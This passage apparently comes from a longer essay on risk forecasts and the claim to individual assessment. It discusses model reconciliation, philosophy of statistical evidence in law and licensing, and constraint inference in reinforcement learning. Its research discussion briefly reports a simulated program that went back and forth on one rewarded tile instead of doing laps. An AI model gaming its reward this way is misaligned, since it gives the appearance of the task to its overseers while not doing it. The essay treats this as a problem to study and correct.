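The computer scientist Roth and the philosophers Tolbert and Weinstein showed that two parties who accept the same data need not keep disagreeing. Their procedure, Reconcile, finds the people for whom two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance. It divides them into those given a higher risk by the first model and those given a higher risk by the second, then compares each model's average prediction for each set with the average real outcome. If the two models' averages for a set differ, at least one is wrong. Reconcile picks the largest error, weighted by the size of the set, and shifts that model's predictions for the set to remove it. It repeats this until the predictions differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of people.

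Reconcile can be applied to the scores from X alone and Z alone, with a tolerance of 20 points. For Nora's group, the score from X is 50%, the score from Z is 20%, and the actual rate is 30%. The score from X is further off, so Reconcile lowers it to 30%. For the group with Z but not X, the score from X is 30%, the score from Z is 60%, and the actual rate is 50%, so Reconcile raises the score from X to 50%. (This leaves out a small rounding step.) Each correction reduces the Brier score by the group's share of people times the square of the shift, or 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so the Brier score for X falls from 0.23 to 0.21.

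The two models' scores now differ by no more than 20 points for any group, so the procedure stops. Nora gets a licence under either model. However, the models give the group with neither X nor Z scores of 30% and 20%, and its actual rate is 10%. Roth and colleagues stress that they guarantee only that the models agree, even if both are wrong.

They also proved that agreement comes quickly. If B₁ and B₂ are the models' starting Brier scores, ε is the tolerance and α is the share of people who may remain in dispute, the number of corrections is at most

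16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²)

With α at 5%, this allows 3,440 corrections in Nora's example, which needed two. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on well-known datasets and never needed more than seven rounds. Disagreement nearly always fell to zero. With more than two models, though, some arbitrariness remains, because the result depended on the order in which they were reconciled. In one dataset, the final error was 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another.

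Two models may also disagree about some people even after they are reconciled. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is in the 1% for whom this happens and gets little comfort from the models' agreement about everyone else. They reply that these cases are few enough for an institution to send to a panel of experts, or that it could use the more favourable prediction. Halving the size of this group would take roughly eight times as much data.

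Models can also agree without any such procedure. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider two teams that each train several models on their own data and combine them. If doubling the number of models would reduce the average squared error from 0.200 to 0.199, the average squared gap between the teams' predictions should be at most 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, a typical difference of about 6 percentage points. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for other common methods, including neural networks. None of these results requires the models to be accurate, so two teams may agree closely on poor predictions.

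### Do more features turn a prediction into an assessment?

A defender of forecasts could accept all this and promise Nora a more detailed model, and more detail often does help. By setting its threshold at 40%, the agency implicitly treats licensing a dangerous driver as 1.5 times as bad as refusing a safe one (0.6/0.4).

| Facts used | Safe drivers refused | Dangerous drivers licensed | Weighted total |
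|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 190 |
| Z | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| X and Z | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| X and Z, plus W for Nora's group | 102 | 12 | 120 |

Adding X to Z changes nobody's decision, but adding W is a real improvement.

However, adding facts soon makes the groups too small to give precise rates. The 56% rate among drivers like Nora who have W comes from 50 people, so its 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 70%. If another fact halved the group and the rate stayed the same, the interval would be about 37% to 75%, and the agency could no longer be confident that the risk was above 40%. Fifteen yes-or-no facts create 32,768 possible groups, more than the 17,542 prison releases in Singh and Castillo's dataset. RisCanvi uses 43 features.

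Developers get around this by making an assumption about how features combine, such as each one adding a fixed number of points. This lets them estimate risks for groups they have hardly seen, but models built on different assumptions may give different estimates for people in those groups. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* adds that some uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet. A college applicant's results may depend on the friends she makes there, which no feature available when she applies can record.

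If someone objects that a model leaves out something important about a person, Roth and colleagues would add it to the model. Their guarantees would hold even if the data recorded the position of every molecule in a person's body. But they guarantee only that models will agree about outcomes. Suppose such a record let the agency predict with certainty that Nora would drive dangerously next year, and the agency refused her a licence. It would be refusing her for something she hadn't done, perhaps because of her genes or her street. On the standard view of desert, she could not yet deserve that refusal. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* makes the related point that adding features to a model of college applicants continues to "hold the decision-subject responsible for the performance of previous" students, even if those students resemble her more and more.

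Adding more detail could still partly deliver what was promised, because one of the new features could be a road test. The assessment would then include Nora's own driving, provided the test had enough weight in the model to change the decision.

Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. A teacher could estimate Karl's risk of failing from his record in other exams or from other students' results in statistics. Both methods are reasonable, and they will usually give different answers. If Karl could resit the exam endlessly under the same conditions, the other students' results would add nothing to his own failure rate. In practice he can't, and Dawid points out that each result might affect Karl's confidence and so his next performance. Other students' results therefore make up for a shortage of evidence about Karl himself.

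### Which objections the mathematics can address

Mathematics is most useful for the diagnosis that the errors are weighted wrongly. If licensing a dangerous driver is *k* times as bad as refusing a safe one, the agency should refuse anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + *k*). Nora's risk is 30%, so the agency should refuse her only if *k* is above 7/3, or about 2.3. The calculation shows people that they are arguing about the value of *k*, but it doesn't determine that value.

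These tests help less when the target is wrong, because they compare scores with whatever outcome the data record, such as arrests instead of crimes. If someone collects a better measure, the same tests can show how far off the old score was. For example, some prisoners return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence, so Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department on rules for identifying genuine reoffending. Reconcile can't settle a dispute about which outcome to record, because it assumes both sides accept the same data.

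The tests can't detect a wrong basis. Suppose Z means "failed a road test" in one country and "lives on a street with many accidents" in another, but the numbers in Nora's table are the same in both. Every calibration check, Brier score and correction would then be the same. A candidate might reasonably accept the score in the first country and object to it in the second.

Once people state what the basis should be, however, developers can build it into a model. Singh and Castillo required their models to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. Dawid suggests that a law could list the characteristics a risk assessment may use, and notes that someone might then appeal because the assessment left out relevant information about his case. The agency could restrict itself to facts about a candidate's own driving and measure how much accuracy it lost. If X were such a fact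 and Z were not, dropping Z would raise the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.23, and Nora would lose her licence.

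## Philosophical arguments for and against a claim to individual assessment

A driver who accepts a risk score from a road test but rejects one based on her street's accident record may be confused about probability. If both scores wrongly refuse the same share of safe drivers and wrongly license the same share of dangerous ones, it isn't obvious what she gains from the road test. If she gains nothing, her preference is a mistake, and anyone who includes it in an AI system's objective preserves that mistake.

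Philosophers have argued about preferences like hers since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples from the courtroom. Chiao (2023) notes in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that critics of algorithms in law usually complain of bias, secrecy or opacity. The arguments below would also apply to a forecast with none of these faults.

### Why 99% seems too little

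Suppose a thousand people attend an event, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers pick one attendee, John, and sue him for getting in without paying, though they have no witness or video of him doing so. John is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, and a civil claim normally needs only a probability above 50%, yet most lawyers and scholars feel a court should not find against him. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if it left the same 1% chance of error.

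*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares this case with one about a bus that caused an injury. If an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, courts accept her evidence. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the local buses, courts typically refuse to hold it liable.

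Some of the resistance in John's case may come from how the errors are distributed. Suppose the organisers sue all thousand people. One court finds against everybody, and another relies on a camera that correctly classifies 95% of those who paid and 95% of those who didn't.

| | Finding against everybody | Relying on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Gatecrashers let off (of 990) | 0 | 49.5 |
| Ticket buyers made to pay (of 10) | 10 | 0.5 |
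| Total errors | 10 | 50 |

The statistic produces a fifth as many errors, but it finds against everyone who bought a ticket. If a wrongful finding is *w* times as bad as letting a gatecrasher off, the camera does better when *w* exceeds 49.5/9.5, or about 5.2. Anyone who weighs wrongful findings that heavily can reject the statistic without a theory about kinds of evidence. Similarly, if another company's bus was to blame in the bus case, the witness would probably have cleared Blue Bus, but a finding based on market share would still go against the company.

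This is the wrong-error-weights diagnosis again, and it doesn't justify the driver's preference for a road test, because her two scores produce the same errors at the same rates. Defending her preference requires explaining why the source of a score matters in itself.

### Evidence that the fact would explain

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) suggested that people find group data inadequate in such cases because it lacks a causal connection to the event in question. In her example, a taxi forces a woman off the road at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would be evidence against Red Cab, because the taxi's being red would explain what he saw. A drunken party that Red Cab had thrown for its drivers that evening would also count, because it would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's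 taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it.

Thomson accepts some statistics as individualised evidence. One example is a sharp difference between the racial make-up of a firm's workforce and that of the local population, because an intention to discriminate might explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Thomson also denies that the reason a causal connection matters is that it raises the probability. In her example, Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred is 95% sure that Bert will lose, and Bert does lose, but Alfred never knew that he would. If Alfred had claimed to know this and told Bert to throw the tickets away, Bert could complain even after they lost, because Alfred invited him to rely on something that was, if true, "just luck" for Alfred. A jury's verdict is weightier than Alfred's advice because officials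 will punish people on the basis of it. Thomson concludes that jurors need evidence that guarantees the defendant's guilt, or at least must be sure enough that they have such evidence.

It follows that a court can wrong a guilty man. If a jury convicts him by tossing a coin, he gets the penalty he deserves, but the jury has still imposed it unjustly. Thomson thinks that people who demand individualised evidence see relying on a bare statistic as a milder form of the same fault, and she says she has considerable sympathy with them.

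Some reply that all evidence is statistical in the end, since we trust witnesses only because people in their position are usually right. Thomson answers that statistics can tell a jury how confident to be that the taxi's colour caused the witness's belief, which is different from having statistics instead of a witness. Enoch and colleagues raise the more serious problem that her argument is tied to a causal theory of knowledge, which they and nearly all other philosophers now reject.

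Her account also distinguishes forecasts based on causes from those based on mere correlations. Forty driving lessons may help to cause safe driving, much as the party helped to cause the crash, so a forecast based on lessons might pass her test. One based on the neighbours' accidents would probably fail, unless something about the street made its residents drive badly. Most predictive models don't make this distinction, so an agency that adopted Thomson's test would have to make it itself.

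### Would the decision have been different?

Enoch and colleagues appeal to sensitivity rather than causation. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who infers from million-to-one odds that her lottery ticket lost would believe the same if it had won. If she had instead read the winning numbers in a newspaper, her belief would be sensitive, because the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers had she won. Similarly, a court that relies on the stadium figures would find against John even if he had bought a ticket, but a video would probably have cleared him. Sensitivity also seems to explain why courts accept DNA matches, even though they depend on statistics about other people. If the suspect were innocent, his DNA would almost certainly not match.

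Sensitivity gives the driver a coherent reason for her preference. Suppose the road test and the street score each wrongly refuse 20% of safe drivers. A candidate who fails the road test would probably have got her licence if she had driven better, whereas the agency would have refused a candidate with a bad street score however she drove. Error rates don't capture this difference because they count only what happened, not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. So the driver can understand probability and still prefer the road test.

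Enoch and colleagues doubt that the reason for wanting individual assessment, though coherent, is a good one. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge, while System B does not require knowledge but is less likely to convict the innocent. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. They say that accuracy always takes priority over any legal value knowledge may have. In the licensing agency's formula, this would make λ so small that assessment could only break ties.

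They nevertheless think that courts should be wary of bare statistics, because verdicts based on them give people no incentive to obey the law. They borrow the idea from Chris Sanchirico, a legal scholar who applied it to evidence of bad character. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and a gatecrasher has to pay $100. If the court relies on the crowd statistics, John will lose $100 if he climbs the fence and $120 if he buys a ticket, so climbing saves him $20. If the court uses a camera that is right 95% of the time, climbing will cost him $95 on average and buying a ticket $25. The law can influence John only if the verdict depends on what he does, which is also what makes a verdict sensitive.

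This argument about incentives supports road tests, since learners who know that the agency will watch them drive have a reason to learn. It gives much less support to individual assessment in health care, where lawmakers insist on it most. A woman of 91 can't decide how quickly her leg will heal, so a forecast of her recovery doesn't weaken her incentives. Enoch and colleagues accept that they have no practical case against statistics where incentives are absent or outweighed. They add that using statistics to allocate resources may not even seem suspicious.

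Other philosophers have proposed different tests. Michael Pardo prefers *safety*, which roughly means that the court could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre doubt its value in their reply, *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). Martin Smith asks whether a mistake would need explaining. If the eyewitness was wrong about the bus, people will want to know why, but if the market share pointed to the wrong company, that was bound to happen 30% of the time. Enoch and colleagues object that an unexplained mistake does just as much harm. An unexplained mistake is harder to correct, though. An appeal can discover that the witness had poor eyesight, but Ofqual could find nothing wrong with a grade except that the student might have been an exception.

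### Loans, eye scans and children at risk

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, takes the argument out of the courtroom. His argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. If people should receive something because they have a certain property, that property is what merits it.
2. Whoever hands it out must therefore be justified in believing that the recipient has the property.
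3. Purely statistical evidence cannot justify that belief.
4. So nobody should hand it out on the strength of an algorithm that supplies only statistical evidence.

To support the first step, Holm imagines a bank that lends to people with full-time jobs. It selects applicants using a file that shows who has a job, but then loses the file and has to predict who has one. The bank's evidence has changed, but applicants still merit loans for having jobs rather than for being likely to have them.

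For the second step, Holm draws on Lara Buchak's work on blame. Suppose someone steals your phone from a room where you left only Jake and Barbara, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You shouldn't blame Jake, even partially in proportion to the ten-in-eleven chance that he did it. You first settle who stole the phone, and then how much you blame them depends on how bad the theft was. Holm thinks allocation works the same way. For the third step, he points to various accounts of what statistical evidence lacks, without choosing between them.

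The second step has an odd result in one of Holm's examples. A county uses an algorithm to decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate, and screens out a girl, Hannah, because only 3 in 10 children with similar records suffer mistreatment. Holm objects that this is purely statistical evidence. But on his principle, the county should send a caseworker only if it is already justified in believing that Hannah is being mistreated. The purpose of an investigation is to find out whether she is, and a 30% chance is surely reason enough to visit. His principle fits final decisions much better than decisions about whom to examine.

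Describing algorithms as purely statistical is also too broad. In another of Holm's examples, a program examines photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for signs of an eye disease and refers patients it classifies as ill to a specialist. The developers learned what the disease looks like from other patients, but when a patient has the disease, it causes the pattern in his own photograph. If he were healthy, the photograph would probably look different. The photograph therefore passes both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test. In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) likewise argue that some probabilities computed by software are not bare statistical evidence, although they raise problems for predictions of reoffending like those in *State v. Loomis*.

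Holm finds it hard to accept that his argument would rule out the eye scans, and he ends with the weaker claim that the lack of proper evidence is a *pro tanto* reason against using an algorithm, a reason that other reasons can outweigh. An institution that uses an algorithm anyway should say openly what it is giving up and why the gain is worth it.

### Treating someone as an individual

People who object to forecasts often say they want to be treated as individuals. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) collects several philosophers' accounts of what this means.

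For Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means judging her accurately, using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Robodebt fails this test because officials could have looked at payslips. But group statistics are relevant information too, so the licensing agency would have to use them alongside the road test, and could rely on them alone if road tests were too costly to be reasonably available. He is among those who doubt that a failure to treat people as individuals is what makes discrimination wrong, and on his reading, asking to be treated as an individual mostly means asking for a better-informed decision.

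Benjamin Eidelson connects the demand for individual assessment with autonomy. People partly make their own lives through their choices, he argues, and anyone who judges them should take that into account. This explains why drivers may resent a price based on age more than one based on speeding fines. But giving weight to people's choices doesn't distinguish individual assessment from prediction. A forecast based on how many lessons a learner chose to take gives some weight to her choices, while a doctor who examines a broken leg assesses the individual without giving any weight to the patient's choices.

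Frederick Schauer rejects the demand for individual assessment because he thinks a test is also a generalisation, only more precise than a stereotype. Binns points out that if precision is the only difference, people who complain about generalisation are really complaining about imprecision. Greater precision usually costs money, so on this view an institution should weigh that cost against the number of people it would otherwise misjudge and the harm to them.

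Schauer also replies to those who want every case judged afresh. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) uses his work to contrast two of Aristotle's maxims. The first is that decision-makers should treat like cases alike, which favours rules. The second is that general terms can't do justice to human behaviour, which favours judging each case on its own. Taken strictly, the second maxim rules out any model with a fixed list of inputs, since the model must give the same answer to everyone whose recorded details match. It would also stop examiners from following a marking scheme. Few students would want that, because an examiner free to weigh anything can mark two equally good essays differently.

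Schauer seems right that all judgement generalises and that people often exaggerate how individual a traditional procedure is. But it doesn't follow that generalisations differ only in precision. In the driver's case, the road test and the street score are equally precise, but only the road test depends on how she drives.

### Why people are not coins

Viganò and colleagues answer Schauer by separating two kinds of generalisation, one from repeated trials of the same thing and one from trials of other things. They were responding to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who imagined giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a predictor that reads the labels. Hedden found this predictor perfectly fair, though it failed nearly every statistical test of fairness he considered. Viganò and colleagues reply that you can learn a coin's bias by tossing that same coin a thousand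 times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it uses records of a thousand other defendants, each released once.

They argue that predicting people from other people's data is pro tanto wrong because it treats a person as a specimen of a type. Predicting someone from her own record alone avoids this, since it doesn't make her answer for anyone else's conduct. David Miller, whom they cite, similarly argues that a candidate's claim to deserve a job can't depend on how other members of her group perform, though it may depend on statistics about her own work. He adds that using evidence about the individual can still be unfair, as when an employer rejects a woman because she in particular is likely to become pregnant.

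Most people's own records are too short to be much use alone. A driver with a 5% chance of an accident each year has a 77% chance of five clean years in a row (0.95⁵), and a driver with twice that risk still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). An insurer that used only each driver's own record could hardly tell the two apart.

The distinction also misclassifies the road test as prediction from group data, because an examiner relies on experience of other drivers to interpret what he sees. A helpful distinction is between the conduct a prediction is based on and the data used to interpret that conduct.

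| Prediction | Based on her own driving | Uses data about other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Her past accident rate, projected forward | Yes | No |
| A road test or a recorder in her car | Yes | Yes |
| Her age and postcode | No | Yes |

Viganò and colleagues base their distinction on the right-hand column. The middle column is closer to what the driver wants, and is also the one a designer could enforce without losing most of the accuracy that other people's data provide.

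### What a forecast cannot make someone deserve

On the standard view of desert described at the start, a person deserves something only because of facts that are already true of her. So a forecast that she will commit a crime, however accurate, can't make her deserve punishment today. She may be dangerous, and the state may have to protect people from her, but protection is a different justification from desert. A court that wants to respect both can let the crime set the maximum sentence and use risk only to choose a sentence below it.

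This argument is strong against punishing people for what they may do, but it doesn't explain the stadium case. John has either climbed the fence or bought a ticket. The statistic is good evidence that he climbed the fence, and if he did, he already deserves to pay. A court that used statistics about the past and was never wrong would give everybody what they deserved. Objecting to such a court requires a further claim like Thomson's, that the way a court imposes a penalty can be unjust even to someone who deserves it.

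School grades fall between these cases. Suppose a student has a chemistry exam next Friday and a perfect forecast shows that she will get a B. One might say that she deserves the B today because she already has the knowledge the exam would reveal, or that she deserves nothing yet because she hasn't written the answers. The choice depends on what a grade is for. The forecast would do as well as the exam if the grade is meant to show universities how much chemistry she knows, but it couldn't replace the exam if the grade is a reward for her performance. Schools use grades for both purposes, which may be why people disagreed about what the students of 2020 had lost.

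Unlike desert, need doesn't depend on what a patient has done. If care based on forecasts gave every patient exactly what she needed, no patient would have a complaint based on need or desert. The practical case for examining patients is that a nurse can often determine their current needs more reliably than a model that predicts them from other people's recoveries. That case weakens as forecasts improve, unless patients also have a claim to be examined by a person, which neither need nor desert establishes.

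Allocating scarce treatments depends even more on forecasts. When two patients need the same intensive-care bed, a doctor has to estimate how much each would gain from it, and can do so only from the outcomes of earlier patients. Sarah Moss thinks we have a duty to consider whether a person may be an exception to a statistic, but that other duties can override it. In her example, an emergency doctor choosing a treatment is obliged to use statistics about the patient's race if doing so would improve that patient's own chance of survival.

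### The right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, by Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, turns a concern like Moss's into a proposed legal right. A decision-maker may not assume that a rule suits a person merely because it works well on average. Before doing her serious harm, it must take proper care to exclude the possibility that she is an exception. How much care it must take depends on three factors:

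- *Individualisation* is how much relevant information about her the rule takes in.
- *Uncertainty* covers both what the decision-maker could still find out and what nobody can know yet.
- *Harm* is what the decision could do to her, and greater harm requires more information and more certainty.

An institution can violate this right without making a mistake. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a rule that recommends sentences by flipping a coin. It will sometimes be correct, but no court should use it, for much the same reason that Thomson's coin-tossing jury wrongs a guilty man. An institution that takes proper care but still makes a mistake has not violated the right.

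They also propose a complaints procedure modelled on American employment law. The person first shows that the institution neglected one of the three factors. The institution can reply that doing better would take significant resources or do disproportionate harm to others. The person can still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those problems. This would move much of the burden of proof to the institution, which can now usually defend itself by pointing to its average accuracy. They think this matters more with algorithms than with human judges, because many institutions may use the same software. A job applicant it undervalues may then be rejected everywhere, whereas someone undervalued by one manager can try another.

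When the licensing agency refuses everyone in a group where only 40 in 100 drive safely, each of those 40 is an exception, but the agency can't tell who they are. It could look for more information, such as a road test. If it can't get any, it has to decide whether a 60% risk justifies a refusal, which is a choice about how much weight to give each kind of error. Cen and Raghavan leave open how to measure harm, so the right requires the agency to make that choice carefully but doesn't specify how much risk justifies a refusal.

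Cen and Raghavan give another, harder example, in which a decision-maker must decide whether to lock up a newborn for life based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. They reject this because too much about the child's life is unknowable, however much information the rule uses. But if the prediction were certain, there would be no uncertainty to weigh, and the three factors would not forbid locking up the baby. Most people would still be horrified, because the baby hasn't done anything. Cen and Raghavan say the right is rooted in dignity, which might be grounds for forbidding it, but they consider dignity too vague to apply directly. As it stands, the right protects people from wrong predictions, so someone who objects to punishing people on any prediction, even a correct one, also needs the argument from desert.

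### When assessment means more mistakes

Individual assessment sometimes harms the people it is supposed to respect. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office decide 1,000 claims and wrongly refuse 50 people, while a forecast would wrongly refuse 20. The 30 extra people go without money they are entitled to, and knowing that somebody read their files would be little comfort. If claimants didn't know who the 30 would be, most might choose the forecast, as Enoch and colleagues expect parents to choose System B.

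Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, raises a similar objection in civil law. He argues that a rule against bare statistics makes it certain that some injured people will lose, whereas discussions of the bus and the stadium concentrate on unfairness to the defendant. His main example is of workers who developed mesothelioma, a painful and often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Doctors thought at the time that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could show which employer's fibre had done so. Under the usual rules of proof, each employer could escape liability, although one of them had almost certainly caused the disease. The courts made exceptions for such claims in a series of cases beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. Ross concludes that justice sometimes requires a court to rely on statistics alone.

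His examples are strong partly because money can be divided. Employers can each pay in proportion to the risk they created, so over many cases nobody pays for much more harm than they caused. Courts can't divide a murder conviction this way. In another of Thomson's examples, Tice and Simonson independently set out to kill the same man. Both shot at him, and a single pellet killed him. Tice fired 95 of the 100 pellets, but nobody can tell who fired the fatal one. A court that convicted Tice alone of murder would take a 5% chance of punishing him for a killing he only attempted.

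The drawbacks of requiring individual assessment also depend on whether it replaces the forecast or is added to it. Suppose the benefits office would refuse 200 claims based on the forecast, 20 of them wrongly, but a caseworker must examine each claim before the refusal takes effect. If the caseworkers approve 15 of those 20, and mistakenly approve 27 of the other 180, wrongful refusals fall from 20 to 5. No claimant is worse off than under the forecast alone, and the public pays for 27 mistaken approvals and 200 examinations. Similarly, if a criminal court must be as sure of guilt as before and must also have evidence about the defendant himself, it can't convict more innocent people than before, though more guilty people may go free. System A looks foolish only because Enoch and colleagues stipulate that it convicts more innocent people.

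Whether to treat assessment as a hard constraint or put a price on it therefore depends largely on who would bear the extra mistakes.

| Decision | Main cost of insisting on assessment | More defensible form |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a past crime | Some guilty people go free | Hard constraint |
| Grading work that students have done | Marking errors | High price |
| Refusing care or benefits | Mistaken approvals and staff time | Hard constraint on refusals only |
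| Compensating an injury | Injured people get nothing | Moderate price |
| Licensing drivers | More accidents | Moderate price |
| Allocating a scarce treatment | Other patients die | Low price |
| Choosing whom to investigate | More needless investigations | Low price |

These are judgements about typical cases, and different facts could change them. A hard constraint against refusing benefits without an individual examination would be difficult to defend if the examinations used up most of the money for the benefits. Most of the philosophers who defend a claim to individual treatment also describe it as pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, though perhaps only strong ones.

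For grades, we should accept a large loss of accuracy to keep individual assessment, because students bear many of the marking errors themselves and can ask for a second marker. There should probably be a limit, since patients also have an interest in whether a medical student's grades are right. Driver licensing is a harder case, because the people who might die if less accurate tests lead to more accidents have no say. A candidate who would rather take the forecast can give up her own claim to a road test, as Robodebt's victims can take a flat payment instead of an assessment, but she can't accept a greater risk of accidents on behalf of cyclists.

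## Learning the constraint from past decisions and preferences

People seem to want individual assessment more strongly in a murder trial than in a driving-licence office, but they rarely write down how much more. An AI system that designs a procedure could try to infer this from past decisions, such as which forecasts an agency adopted and which it rejected. Researchers have built several methods for doing so, but each depends on an assumption that nobody can check from the recorded behaviour alone.

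### What an expert avoids

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding certain behaviour. If the designer forgets to penalise something harmful, the program may learn to do it if that earns more reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) proposes inferring the missing prohibition from the behaviour of an expert who already respects it. In its example, a traveller can reach a goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. From records of the expert taking the slower bridge, the program infers that there is some reason to avoid the quicker one, though it has no information about the lion.

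The method needs records of the expert's behaviour, a simulator without the constraint, and the reward the expert is pursuing. It assumes that experts choose a route with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the route's reward and β measures how reliably they choose higher-reward routes. Suppose the lower bridge has a reward of 10, the upper bridge has a reward of 8, and β is 1. An expert free to use both would take the upper bridge only 12% of the time (1/(1 + e²)), while one who had to avoid the lower bridge would always take the upper one. If ten experts in a row take the upper bridge, a prohibition on the lower one is by far the better explanation. If β were 0.1, experts would take the upper bridge 45% of the time even without a prohibition, so each trip would be much weaker evidence of one.

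Taken to its limit, this reasoning would forbid everything that no expert happened to do. The earlier method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with no prohibitions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the behaviour. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network and penalise it for forbidding too much.

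The researchers tested the method on a simulated track where a program earned 3 points each time it drove onto certain tiles. The program was supposed to do laps, but when given only the reward, it went back and forth on one tile. The method learned from an expert to avoid this. It also taught two simulated robots to stay out of a forbidden area. The researchers then applied the prohibition learned from one robot to two others, one with a different body and one with two disabled legs. Both performed about as well as an expert. Two rival methods also kept these robots out of the forbidden area, but ruled out so much else that the robots did worse than robots that ignored the constraint.

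Anwar and colleagues assume that constraints are absolute, so their method can learn what an expert avoids but not whether she would do it for a high enough reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) relaxes this assumption by allowing a limited amount of violation on average, but it still assumes the reward is known. Liu, Luo and colleagues noted in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had been testing these methods in hand-made environments with demonstrations they had generated themselves.

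If a licensing agency's records list only who got a licence, no method can reveal from them that the agency insists on road tests, because an agency that licensed the same people based on forecasts instead would have identical records.

### What the agency's refusals reveal

Suppose the records do show how the agency decided, and λ is again the number of errors that one missing assessment is worth. If the agency keeps its road test, which makes 100 errors per 1,000 candidates, instead of using a forecast that makes E errors per 1,000, then λ is at least (100 − E)/1,000. This lower bound is 0.02, as before, for a forecast with 80 errors, and 0.09 for one with 10.

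No number of rejected forecasts can prove that the agency has a hard constraint. Each refusal sets a lower bound on λ, and any λ above the highest bound explains all of them. Refusing more tempting offers can raise that bound. If the agency refused to skip one road test even though the examiner could have used the time to prevent three errors elsewhere, its λ would be at least 3. That is very high, but an agency with a finite λ would still skip the test if doing so prevented enough errors elsewhere.

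A single acceptance is more informative because it rules out a prohibition. If the agency lets a forecast decide 200 easy cases to avoid 15 errors, its λ is at most 15/200, or 0.075. This acceptance and the agency's refusal of the forecast with 80 errors together put λ between 0.02 and 0.075, if the agency values every assessment equally.

These calculations also assume that the agency believes what the developers tell it about the forecast. The table shows what happens if it expects twice as many errors as they claim.

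| Errors the developers claim | Lowest λ if the agency believes them | Lowest λ if it expects twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Moderate distrust can explain why the agency turned down the first forecast, even if it cares only about errors. It can't explain the last refusal, because the agency would have to expect more than ten times as many errors as the developers claim. Moderate distrust may be reasonable. Ofqual tested its grading model with perfect rankings, which it could not have in practice, and Amsterdam's fraud model did worse in use than its developers had hoped.

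The agency might also have turned down the first forecast because it rejects too many safe drivers, which would reflect how the agency weighs different errors. Or its officials may have feared blame if something went wrong. Running the forecast alongside the road test for a few years could test the distrust explanation. If the forecast did as well as promised and the agency still refused it, distrust would be a less likely reason.

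### Why more data may not help

A system couldn't tell which of these explanations is right just by watching the agency for longer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what someone wants. The paper describes a person as a combination of a *reward function*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which is how she turns her wants into actions, including any mistakes she makes. Any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the person wanted.

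An agency that always keeps its road test may value individual assessment and choose accordingly. Or it may follow habit and want nothing in particular, or hate road tests and always choose the option it likes least. All three explanations fit the same choices, so even a system that predicted those choices perfectly couldn't infer which explanation was true.

The last explanation is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations wouldn't rule it out. It is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, since it only reverses what the agency wants and how it chooses. Habit is probably a simpler explanation than either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that any realistic account of a human being is complicated, because it has to describe many specific biases.

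They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't deduce these from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The methods above rely on them too. Anwar and colleagues assume that experts mostly pursue the reward, and calculating λ requires assuming that the agency weighs errors consistently. Asking the officials for their reasons would help, but only if the system assumes that people usually mean what they say, because speech is also behaviour that it has to interpret.

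### What an aid programme valued

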